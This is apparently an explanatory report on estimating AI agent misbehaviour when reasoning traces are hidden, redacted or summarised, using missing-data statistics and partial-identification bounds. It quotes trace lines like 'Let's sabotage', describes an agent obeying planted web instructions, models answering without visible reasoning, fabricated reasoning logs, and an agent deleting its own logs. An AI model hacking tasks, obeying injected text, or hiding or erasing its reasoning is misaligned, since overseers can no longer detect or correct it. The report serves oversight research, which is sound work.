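# Drawing safety conclusions from AI reasoning traces that are only partly visible

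## What reasoning traces are and who can read them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI model writes while it works on a task, before or between its actions. These models are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since about 2024, developers have trained many of them, called reasoning models, to write at length before answering. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, explains that without written reasoning a model has no chance to correct a mistake before it answers. A model that writes first can restate the problem, try an approach, check the intermediate results and drop what fails.

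Many reasoning models now work as agents, meaning that software lets them call tools, for instance to search the web, edit files or run code, and feeds the results back to them. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, including its actions, its outputs and any reasoning. *Thinking Mode*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, prints a short run in full. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in its trace that it needs the date first, tells the user so, and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then writes in its trace that tomorrow is 20 April and calls a weather tool. When the forecast comes back, it writes that it has the result and answers the user. The message to the user is empty at the step where the model calls the weather tool, so anyone without the trace sees a tool call with a date in it and has to guess the reason. The reason is easy to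 guess here, but it may not be in a run of several hundred steps through a company's code.

The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model generated it. Providers often show a summary instead, usually written by another model. A raw trace that an overseer cannot read is a hidden trace for that overseer, even if the developer's staff can read it.

A monitor is a model or a person that reads a run and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Most monitors are models because there is too much for people to read. In earlier work on agents that exploit flaws in their tasks, OpenAI pointed out that no person can practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. Once a monitor flags something, the surrounding system can block the response, swap in a safer action or send the run for closer review. An action-only monitor sees actions and outputs but not reasoning, and is usually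 weaker than a monitor that can read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes watching the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

### Why overseers want the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the standard statement of the case for monitoring reasoning traces. It gives two reasons why a trace might expose what an agent is doing: the model has to write out its reasoning on some tasks, and tends to do so on others.

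The first reason is that nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a stack of layers for each token they produce. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token as input. So for a given length of text, the longest chains of dependent steps have to run through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues argue that this text is mostly legible because initial training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use language as people do, though a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Severe harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack probably need long planning, and if so, some of that planning should appear in readable form.

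The argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace on hard tasks, so the incriminating part could be elsewhere. The worst harms also may not require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work, where a short careless or hostile action could cause serious harm.

The second reason, mere tendency, is even less reliable because a tendency can change. Training that rewards shorter traces might weaken it, and so might a model's awareness that someone reads them. Tendency may still have produced much of the practical value so far, but nobody has worked out how much of that value comes from it and how much from necessity.

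Traces are unusually candid because developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and, in the plain version of the method, leave the trace ungraded. The trace can therefore contain things that the same training would penalise in an output, including an intention to cheat. When a user asks an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Korbak and colleagues collect phrases from real traces such as "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the last example, the agent was following instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions would have seen the payment but not the reason for it. Reviewers have also used traces to spot broken tests and to notice when a model has worked out that it is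 being evaluated.

A sentence like "Let's sabotage" in a reasoning trace is strong evidence of misalignment, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence of alignment. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a model can be misaligned with nothing visibly wrong in its trace when the task does not require written steps.

Even so, overseers currently have no equally good substitute for reasoning traces. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that written reasoning is currently the most informative signal for monitoring and is under significant pressure. The report treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient by itself in other cases. It considers methods that examine the network's internals promising but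 too immature to make up for the loss of written reasoning.

Some of that pressure became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Gizmodo quoted the company's safety documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's traces can be monitored. According to The Stack, OpenAI also found empty or nearly empty traces more often than before. An overseer who is allowed to read such a trace learns very little from it. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research wrote of the model, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that confused reporting could set off "a race into unmonitorability". Both had co-written the 2025 paper, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

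### Four tiers of access

Most overseers see a model's reasoning only in some reduced form or not at all. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the forms into four access tiers, ordered by how close each is to the model's computation.

1. Model internals: the numerical activity inside the network. A researcher who holds a model's parameters can, for example, train a small classifier on that activity to test whether it encodes a given reasoning step.
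2. The raw trace: the tokens a model such as DeepSeek-R1 prints before its answer, with nothing taken out.
3. The summary: a shortened, filtered or compressed version that the provider releases instead, such as the digest of Claude's reasoning that Anthropic returns on request.
4. The final explanation: what the agent tells its user. In the Hangzhou run this is the line in which the model announces that it will look up the date first.

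Each step down the list can remove something a monitor needs or add something that was never there. A summary might drop the hesitations and reversals, for instance. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two tiers, so their claims about summaries are reasoned expectations.

They also stress that access describes only what has been disclosed. Being able to read a trace doesn't guarantee that it is complete or that the reader can interpret it correctly. In one of their tests, a jury of three language models judged whether DeepSeek-14B's security analyses of computer code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the raw trace, the final answer and the reference answer, but its verdict matched that of human reviewers in 42% of cases. Giving the most common verdict every time would have matched in 53%.

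### What the providers return

Which tier a customer gets depends on the provider, the model and often a single setting in the request.

Anthropic's rules as of late November 2026 are the most explicit. No setting returns the raw trace. A customer can request a summary, which a different model from the one doing the work writes. The other option is an empty reasoning field, which is the default on all the recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and other models from that time return summaries by default. A company that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without specifying a display setting would have lost its summaries without deciding to.

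The empty field comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software has to send this copy back unchanged during tool use so that the model can continue its reasoning. The complete trace may therefore sit in the customer's own logs, in a form that only Anthropic can decrypt. Anthropic's systems also sometimes redact part of the reasoning for safety reasons, and the customer then gets an encrypted block with no readable text. If customers instead ask the model to recite its reasoning in the answer, it may refuse.

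Several recent Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls, addressed to the person watching. When summaries are switched on, these notes come back in the same format as summaries of reasoning. This mixes text from the fourth tier into the third, and someone monitoring the agent cannot tell which is which.

OpenAI also withholds the raw text, according to a guide that by late November covered GPT-6.2. It returns a summary only if the request asks for one, and for its latest models it may first require the customer's organisation to verify itself. Every customer gets a count of reasoning tokens. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a mid-2026 version of the guide, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer in that example can't see 86% of what the model wrote.

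By default, Google returns only the final output. According to the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 4 Argon, customers can turn on summaries of the reasoning, and every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature whether or not they do. Even with summaries turned on, one can be missing because the model reasoned too little to summarise, the content was an image, or the service had a fault. Google also reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a customer can at least check whether a missing summary goes with a short trace.

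Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, keep every token and inspect the internals. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, documentation for a program that runs such models, shows the usual format for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen3, which is plain-text reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the answer. Even customers of DeepSeek's hosted service receive the chain of thought, in a separate field from the answer. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and a user in the developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* confirmed that it gives full access to the reasoning text that the company's hosted models withhold. Open weights do not guarantee a trace, though, because users of DeepSeek's current models and of Qwen3 can switch the reasoning off.

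### Reasons for withholding raw traces, and the replies

Anthropic says it provides summaries because they keep the full benefit of the reasoning "while preventing misuse", but its guide does not specify what kind of misuse.

OpenAI strips stored reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation. The reason it gives is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A raw trace is valuable for this because it records how the stronger model got to its answer. DeepSeek, by contrast, told users in an earlier version of its guide that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning. Withholding traces to stop copying is therefore a commercial judgment on which serious competitors have differed.

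There is also a safety argument for hiding traces. The newsletter essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, which criticizes the practice, attributes two motives to OpenAI at the launch of one of its early reasoning models. OpenAI wanted to protect its competitive advantage, and it feared that publishing the traces would create an incentive to clean them up in training. A model trained that way might learn not to write down its bad thoughts, leaving an overseer nothing to catch. But a trace that nobody has cleaned up can contain unsafe material, which is a reason not to show it to the public.

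Korbak and colleagues take this worry seriously. They grant that visible traces would let users notice and report problems, but they also expect legal and reputational pressure to make public traces "look safe". They recommend neither showing traces to users nor hiding them. Some of them are safety researchers outside the big developers, so commercial interest alone cannot explain their position.

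The critics' most concrete complaint is about money. At that launch, developers paid for every token of reasoning and did not receive even a summary. They can get summaries now, but Anthropic and OpenAI still charge for the full hidden text, as does Google, on the grounds that the model has to generate all of it to reach the answer. That seems a fair explanation of the cost, but customers cannot check what they paid for.

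The case for keeping raw traces secret is weaker when it comes to outside oversight. The worry that traces will be cleaned up is a reason not to train on them and perhaps not to publish them. It has little force against letting a few outside assessors read raw traces in confidence, provided their verdicts never feed back into training. The worry about copying is also weaker here, because a rival needs traces in bulk, while an assessor can learn a good deal from a sample. Both worries do support withholding raw traces from general customers, who are often the ones running the agents.

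### The question for an overseer

Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 agent runs. The logs contain raw traces for runs on an open-weight model, summaries for runs on a hosted model with summaries switched on, and an empty reasoning field for the rest. The company's monitor has access to some form of reasoning in 600 runs and detects that the agent broke a rule in 12 of those, or 2%.

The company wants to know the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of all its runs, visible and hidden, in which the agent did the prohibited thing. The visible-only estimate applies the 2% rate from the readable runs to all 1,000, which is right only if the unread runs resemble the read ones. They may not, because the model, provider, settings and redactions all helped determine which runs were readable, and any of these could be correlated with how the agents behaved. What can the company say about all 1,000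 runs when it can read only 600?

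## Why some traces are missing

Whether the 2% rate in the 600 readable runs is a good estimate for all 1,000 depends on why the other 400 have no readable reasoning. If a failing server lost those traces by chance, the readable runs are a fair sample and 2% is a reasonable estimate. If a safety filter removed the traces because of what the agent wrote, the readable runs are only those that passed the filter, and 2% is probably too low.

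### Six reasons for a gap

1. The model did not reason on that call. Anthropic's recent models decide for themselves whether a request needs reasoning, and may skip it on an easy one. On some models a customer can also force a tool call, and the response then opens with the call and contains no reasoning.
2. The customer's setting left the text out, as the default does on Anthropic's recent models.
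3. A safety filter redacted the text.
4. A fault dropped it, so that text the customer had asked for never came.
5. Nobody kept it. A customer of OpenAI with a zero-data-retention agreement, for instance, has to store the reasoning items itself, and a log can also lose them later.
6. The provider never releases it, as with the raw traces of all current Claude models.

In the first case, the model never wrote a trace, so none is hidden. To separate this case from the other five, an overseer can first check the count of reasoning tokens. The documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library describes a count that covers the raw reasoning, not the summary the customer may have received. If the count is above zero but there is no text, the model reasoned and the text went missing somewhere. OpenAI's count works the same way.

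On Claude models, the form of the response further narrows down why a trace is missing. If the model skipped reasoning, the response has no reasoning block. If the customer turned off the reasoning display, the response has an ordinary reasoning block with an empty text field and an encrypted signature. Safety redaction produces a different type of block. The match between form and cause isn't perfect, since the progress notes that some Claude models write between tool calls can also come back as empty blocks.

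Faults are harder to recognise. The overseer has to establish that the customer asked for a summary, that the model reasoned and that no summary arrived. This requires a log that includes the request settings, and even then the provider may have withheld the summary on purpose. If the log contains only the conversation, the overseer can't tell whether the model never wrote the missing text, the provider never sent it or the customer never saved it.

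In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began sending a request header called "redact-thinking". Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, described it on Hacker News as a change to the interface only, although the name suggests a safety filter. He said the header hid the reasoning to save time and that users could opt out. He added that transcripts stored locally while the header was on would contain no reasoning, even though the model had reasoned as usual.

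The length of a hidden block's encrypted signature also gives a rough estimate of how much the model wrote in that block, but not what it wrote. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a programmer who posts as benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 17,871 reasoning blocks from their own Claude Code sessions. In the 7,146 blocks that still had text, signature length correlated closely with text length (0.971).

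### Rubin's three conditions

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Donald Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. He used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random", and statisticians later settled on three labels. Applying those labels to agent runs requires three symbols. R is 1 if the overseer can read the trace of a run and 0 if not. Y is 1 if a full reading of the run would find misbehaviour and 0 if not. X stands for the features the log records for every run, such as the model, date, number of steps and available tools.

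- Missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). Every run has the same chance of being readable.
- Missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance may differ between long and short runs, but among runs with the same recorded features it is the same for misbehaving and innocent ones.
- Missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) depends on Y even when X is fixed. Among long runs on the same model and the same day, say, the misbehaving ones are less likely to be readable.

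The middle condition can be rewritten as a statement about misbehaviour, P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X), which means that misbehaviour is as common in hidden runs as in visible runs with the same recorded features. This version is usually more helpful to an overseer, who wants to know about Y. Definitions of the boundary differ slightly. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, count visibility that depends only on recorded features as completely at random, whereas under the definitions above it is missing at random.

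Rubin showed that likelihood and Bayesian methods can leave the missingness process out of the model if the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern visibility are separate from those under study. For methods based on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, Rubin also requires the data to be "observed at random". The analyst still has to use all the recorded data, including X, so missing at random does not justify the visible-only estimate, which discards X.

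### Which gap falls under which condition

| Reason for the gap | Likely condition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not reason | Not at random | Models skip reasoning on particular kinds of request and may err more often there |
| A setting left the text out | At random | The setting usually follows the application, the model and the date, which a log can record |
| A safety filter redacted it | Not at random | The filter reacts to the content of the reasoning |
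| A fault dropped it | Varies | A chance server failure is completely at random; many faults single out certain kinds of run |
| Nobody kept it | At random | Retention usually follows age and software, unless the agent can reach its own logs |
| The provider never releases it | At random, but only formally | The choice of model settles visibility, and no readable runs of that model exist for comparison |

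Calls without reasoning can still contain misbehaviour, even though the model presumably skips reasoning when a task is easy. In April 2026, Cherny reviewed five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. The turns on which Claude had made things up (a version number for a payments service, part of a code identifier, a list of software packages) contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. That is a handful of turns from one user, and fabrication is only one kind of misbehaviour. Still, an overseer who excluded calls without traces would have discarded the bad ones. It makes more sense to keep such calls and judge them on their actions alone.

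The Claude Code header shows how even a setting can distort an estimate. In benvanik's logs, every reasoning block had readable text until 4 March 2026. The readable share was 98.5% on 5 March, 75.3% on 7 March, 41.6% on 8 March and zero from 12 March, which looks like a staged rollout. For a few days, whether a block was readable may have been largely a matter of chance, but over the whole period it depended almost entirely on the date, and other things changed with the date. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, the day before the first blanks. An estimate based only on the readable blocks from January to April would therefore mostly describe Claude at high effort, although many of the hidden runs used medium effort.

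A change to how reasoning is displayed can also affect a model's behaviour by accident. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. The agent could therefore have worked better in one session than in another when only the display of reasoning differed.

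Log retention limits usually don't bias the sample, because a company that deletes logs after 30 days loses good and bad runs alike. But benvanik's January sessions are missing from the analysis because, by the programmer's account, Claude deleted the logs. Nothing suggests a motive, and the deletion may have been an accident. Still, when an agent can delete its own logs, or a developer chooses which traces to publish, whether a trace is visible could depend directly on whether the agent misbehaved.

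Customers can cause the same problem with one line of code that saves only ordinary reasoning blocks. Anthropic warns that such code silently drops the redacted ones. The gap in the log then looks like a routine retention problem, but a safety filter had flagged all of the missing reasoning.

### Empty summaries from o3

In July 2025, developers using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 began to complain that it often returned no reasoning summaries. The first post in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* came from a developer who had asked for detailed summaries and, more than 90% of the time, got none. In a call logged in the post, the model produced 560 output tokens, 512 of them reasoning, and then called a function. The summary was an empty list, even though the token count shows that the model had reasoned and the request settings show that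 summaries were turned on. Another developer in the thread got summaries about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's staff replied that the likely cause was a problem with the model's behaviour, and that the gaps were more common in longer, multi-turn conversations and especially when the model called tools before writing its final text. They said OpenAI had rolled back the underlying change, but several developers answered that nothing had improved, and one saw the same problem with GPT-5. Later in the thread, OpenAI called the omissions "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request offers the model tools, and recommended leaving tools out where possible. People monitoring agents can't follow that advice, because agents need tools. Summaries were still occasionally empty on GPT-5.2.

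The traces were clearly not missing completely at random. Gaps were more common in long conversations with many tool calls, which also give an agent the most opportunity to do harm. Chats that end after one harmless answer would be over-represented among the readable runs, so an estimate of harm based only on those runs would probably be too low.

It is less clear whether the summaries were missing at random. The log records the length of a conversation and the presence of tools. If nothing else affected the chance of a summary, an overseer could compare hidden runs with visible runs of similar length and tool use. But OpenAI tentatively attributed the gaps to the model's behaviour rather than to a server, so the chance of a summary could also have depended on what o3 was reasoning about. One developer suspected that the reasoning before a tool call was too short to summarise, which might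 explain some blanks but probably not the one with 512 tokens of reasoning. Missing at random is a sensible working assumption here, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it. Other faults are easier to classify. When "concise" summaries began to come back empty in March 2026, as developers reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the gap depended on a setting that every request records.

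In one reply in the o3 thread, a developer who was tired of blank screens described adding a second language model that wrote "fake" reasoning for users whenever the summary was empty. This ought to worry anyone who reads logs that someone else has assembled. If the fake text reached the logs, a monitor would treat those runs as visible and judge them on reasoning written by a model that had not done the work.

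### Redacted reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, usually returned its full reasoning to customers, unlike its successors. But according to *Thinking encryption*, a guide from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that resells Claude, safety systems occasionally flagged part of the reasoning, and the customer then received some or all of that block in encrypted form. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 confirms this in almost the same words. The model could still use the encrypted passage, but the customer could not read it.

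When a filter redacts misbehaving runs more often than others, a redaction is itself evidence of misbehavior. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 runs misbehave, and that the filter redacts half of those and 1% of the rest. It then hides 10 misbehaving runs and about 10 others, so a redacted run has about an even chance of being a misbehaving one. Of the roughly 980 runs that remain readable, 10 misbehave, so an estimate based only on those runs is about 1% when the true rate is 2%. An overseer who drops redacted runs as unreadable therefore underestimates the rate of misbehavior and discards the runs most likely to have misbehaved.

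The strength of a redaction as evidence depends on what the filter looks for, which Anthropic's documentation does not specify. The filter might react to a dangerous topic that a user raised, even if the model was declining the request. Anthropic also gives developers a test phrase that triggers a redacted block, so some redactions in a log may be tests.

The signal from redaction may have been clearest with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the model showed the rest of its reasoning and an encrypted passage stood out. According to AWS, Claude 4 models produce no redacted blocks and encrypt the full reasoning of every call in the signature, so a flagged passage would look like any other. However, Anthropic's current guide lists redacted blocks as a separate type that customers may still receive. An overseer should record any redacted blocks as a feature of the run, but this does not make the hidden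 text missing at random in any useful sense, because there are no runs with the same redaction and a readable trace.

### What the log can and cannot settle

A larger invented example helps show which of the three conditions an overseer can check. A company has logs of 10,000 agent runs, half short and half long, and can read 4,000 of the traces. For now, we assume that reading a trace always reveals any misbehaviour in the run and never produces a false positive.

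| | All runs | Visible | Misbehaving among the visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 5,000 | 3,600 | 9 | 1,400 |
| Long runs | 5,000 | 400 | 31 | 4,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 6,000 |

The visible-only estimate is 40 in 4,000, or 1%. The rate is 0.25% among visible short runs and 7.75%, 31 times as high, among visible long runs. Short runs make up half of the log but nine-tenths of what the company can read.

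The company can rule out "completely at random" without reading any more of the traces. If every run had the same 40% chance of being visible, about 2,000 of the 5,000 short runs would be visible, give or take a few dozen. The actual figure is 3,600, which is too far from 2,000 to be plausibly due to chance. Although the data can refute this condition, they can never confirm it. If exactly 2,000 short and 2,000 long runs had been visible, the company would have found no link between visibility and length, but visibility might still have been linked to misbehaviour.

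To choose between the other two conditions, the company would have to know whether hidden long runs misbehave more often than visible ones. Here are two accounts of the 5,000 long runs.

| Long runs | Hidden runs misbehave at the visible rate, 7.75% | One hidden run in five misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and misbehaving | 31 | 31 |
| Visible and innocent | 369 | 369 |
| Hidden and misbehaving | about 357 | 920 |
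| Hidden and innocent | about 4,243 | 3,680 |
| Chance that a misbehaving run is visible | 8% | 3.3% |
| Chance that an innocent run is visible | 8% | 9.1% |

In the left-hand account, the traces are missing at random because misbehaving and innocent runs are equally likely to be visible. In the right-hand account, they are missing not at random because a misbehaving run is just over a third as likely to be visible as an innocent one. But both accounts exactly match the only three numbers the log has about long runs, which are 31, 369 and 4,600 hidden.

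Molenberghs and colleagues prove that this is always so. They start with any model in which the data are missing not at random, fitted to the observed data, and rewrite it as the product of three parts: how often each pattern of visible and hidden values occurs, how the visible values are distributed within each pattern, and how the hidden values are distributed given the visible ones. The observed data constrain only the first two parts. The third comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions, and because its probabilities always add up to one, it drops out of the calculation of how well the model fits. The analyst can therefore replace it with the version that makes the data missing at random without changing the fit. In their simplest case, one measurement is always present and another is sometimes missing, and the replacement gives the missing values the same distribution as the observed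 ones with the same first measurement. If the first measurement is run length and the second is misbehaviour, this turns the right-hand account into the left-hand one.

Statisticians have nevertheless published tests of "at random" against "not at random", and software can run them. Molenberghs and colleagues do not dismiss these tests, but point out that each is valid only if the alternative model it assumes is true. For example, a company could assume an exact formula for how misbehaviour lowers the chance that a trace is visible, and the data might then favour one condition over the other. That result would depend on the formula, which the company could not verify from the log.

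A bigger log of the same kind would not help either. A million runs would make the 7.75% estimate much more precise, but the company would still have no evidence on whether the hidden long runs misbehaved at that rate or at 20%.

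## What the visible traces prove without further assumptions

The company with 10,000 runs can put bounds on its misbehaviour rate without assuming anything about the traces it cannot read. It found misbehaviour in 40 runs, so the rate is at least 0.4%. It also found that 3,960 runs were free of misbehaviour, which leaves at most 6,040 runs, or 60.4%, that could have involved it.

### Worst-case bounds

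The economist Charles Manski worked out the general form of this argument in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells his example, in which a researcher surveys homeless people and wants to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again.

The derivation starts from the law of total probability, which splits the rate for a whole population into the rates for two groups, weighted by their size. As before, R is 1 if the trace is readable and Y is 1 if the run misbehaved:

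P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

The log supplies three of the four terms on the right. The misbehaviour rate among visible runs is 1%, the visible share is 40% and the hidden share is 60%. The log has nothing on the misbehaviour rate among hidden runs. If we call that rate h, the equation becomes:

P(Y = 1) = 0.01 × 0.4 + h × 0.6 = 0.004 + 0.6h

The share of hidden runs that misbehaved, h, lies between 0 and 1. If h is 0, the overall misbehaviour rate is 0.4%, and if h is 1, it is 60.4%. These are the worst-case bounds. The identified range runs from one to the other and contains every misbehaviour rate that fits both the data and the stated assumptions. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the same formula for the probability of any event. The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of the runs are hidden.

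The bounds are also sharp, meaning no better analysis of the same log could narrow them. Molinari proves that every value in the range, including both ends, matches some possible set of hidden outcomes. For example, the rate would be 30% if about 49% of the hidden runs misbehaved, and nothing in the log rules that out.

All of this assumes that every visible trace was read correctly. If a language model did the reading, the company can instead bound its error rates, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that such bounds translate directly into bounds on the rate of misbehavior. Suppose the monitor catches at least 80% of misbehaving runs and flags at most 0.5% of innocent ones. About 20 of the 40 flags could then be false, which would halve the bottom of the range to 0.2%. If the flags are all correct but the monitor missed 10 runs, the top rises only to 60.5%, because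 the 6,000 unread runs account for nearly all of it.

### Why a bigger log does not help

With a million runs and the same visible share and visible rate, the range would still be 0.4% to 60.4%, because the hidden share would be the same. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems. Statistical imprecision comes from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem would remain even in an infinite sample, and only better data can reduce it. If the company could read 9,000 of its original 10,000 traces, the range would be 10 points wide.

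A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the company treats its 10,000 runs as a sample from a longer stream, the usual 95% interval for the 1% rate is about 0.7% to 1.3%. With a million runs it would be 0.97% to 1.03%. Both intervals apply only to the misbehaviour rate among readable runs, so the company could report 1% with a tiny margin of error and still be wrong about the rate across all runs by a factor of fifty.

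To allow for both problems, statisticians put a margin around the range. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) follows the standard approach of widening the estimated range by some number of standard errors at each end, so that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability wherever in the range it lies. This gives roughly 0.3% to 61.2% for 10,000 runs and 0.39% to 60.5% for a million, so the margin accounts for very little of the width.

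More labels help when they cover the kinds of runs that lacked them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agent runs into 48 cells by length, type of task and intensity of tool use. It checks an automated judge in a cell only if the cell has at least five labelled runs of each outcome. The cells that met this requirement covered on average 21% of the runs of interest with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Where labels are lacking, the method gives a set of possible values instead of a single rate.

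### What each added assumption buys

The company can narrow its range by adding evidence from the agents' actions or assumptions about the hidden runs.

| What the company adds | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 60.4% |
| Hidden runs are at least as bad as visible ones | 1% | 60.4% |
| Hidden runs are no worse than visible ones | 0.4% | 1% |
| Actions prove misbehaviour in 60 hidden runs | 1% | 60.4% |
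| Actions prove it in 60 hidden runs, and at least half of hidden misbehaviour shows in actions | 1% | 1.6% |
| Hidden runs misbehave exactly as often as visible ones | 1% | 1% |

The visible-only estimate depends on the assumption in the last row, that h equals 1%. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, study weaker "monotone" assumptions that replace such an equality with an inequality, and note that their results apply directly to missing outcomes. If hidden runs are at least as bad as visible ones, h is at least 1%, and the overall rate is at least 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 1%. The visible-only estimate is then a lower bound on the overall rate, and the upper bound stays the same.

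It is reasonable to assume that hidden traces are at least as bad as visible ones when a safety filter hid them, or when they went missing mostly in long runs with many tool calls. This assumption would be a mistake if the company's staff opened traces only after something looked suspicious, because the readable runs would then be the worst ones. The estimate from visible traces alone would then be an upper bound instead of a lower bound.

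Testing for COVID-19 in early 2020 had the same structure. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) reports that by 6 April health services had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without assumptions, the range for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide for each place. But testing was mostly for people with symptoms or close contact with a case, so it was safe to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Manski and Molinari also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Together, these assumptions narrowed the ranges to 0.1–51.7% for Illinois, 0.8–64.5% for New York and 0.3–51.0% for Italy.

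The log does not show how the hidden runs behaved, so determining the direction of the inequality requires knowing how the traces went missing.

Evidence from actions is better because it can raise the floor without any assumption about unread reasoning. Suppose the action logs of 60 hidden runs show the agent deleting files that its instructions told it to leave alone. The company now knows of 100 misbehaving runs, so the rate is at least 1%. The 60 runs are also 1% of the hidden ones, so the company has proved the monotone assumption for this set of runs. An alarm from an action-only monitor would not be enough, because some alarms are false.

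Lowering the ceiling is harder, because the other 5,940 hidden runs might all have misbehaved in ways that left no mark on their actions. To exclude this, the company has to assume something about how often misbehaviour shows in actions. If at least half of hidden misbehaviour does, the 60 proven cases mean that at most 120 hidden runs misbehaved, and the overall rate is at most 160 in 10,000, or 1.6%. That assumption lowers the ceiling by almost 59 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the share that shows could be as low as a quarter, the ceiling is 2.8%. At a tenth it is 6.4%, and at one in a hundred it is back to 60.4%. Researchers have measured this share for some kinds of misbehaviour, but a company that uses their figure also has to assume that its own hidden runs are similar.

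Changes in visibility over time can also narrow the range of possible misbehaviour rates. Suppose the company could read 95% of its traces on Monday and 40% on Friday, and found misbehaviour in 1% of all Monday's runs and 0.4% of all Friday's. The true rate was then between 1% and 6% on Monday and between 0.4% and 60.4% on Friday. If it was the same on both days, it must lie in both ranges, so Friday's rate was also between 1% and 6%. The narrowest range does not always contribute most. In Manski's example, three clinicians' patients have survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it is between 50% and 60%, and both limits come from the two wider ranges.

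The visible traces can disprove a claim of equal rates, though not the monotone assumption. If the company had found misbehaviour in 8% of all Friday's runs, the two days' ranges would not overlap, so the rates could not have been equal. The staged rollout in Claude Code might have suited this method if Anthropic had not lowered the default reasoning effort in the same week.

Language models can also supply extra measurements. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used language models to score customer-service conversations, some of which had no customer rating. They assumed that among customers with the same true rating and recorded features, the scores were unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The scores did not have to be accurate. In partly simulated tests, the resulting ranges were about 89%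 narrower than ranges without the scores. A company could score the actions in all its runs the same way. But the assumption would fail if misbehaviour were subtler in runs with hidden traces than in runs with visible ones. This might happen if the visible traces came from a weak open-weight model and the hidden ones from a stronger hosted model.

### Two worlds with the same record

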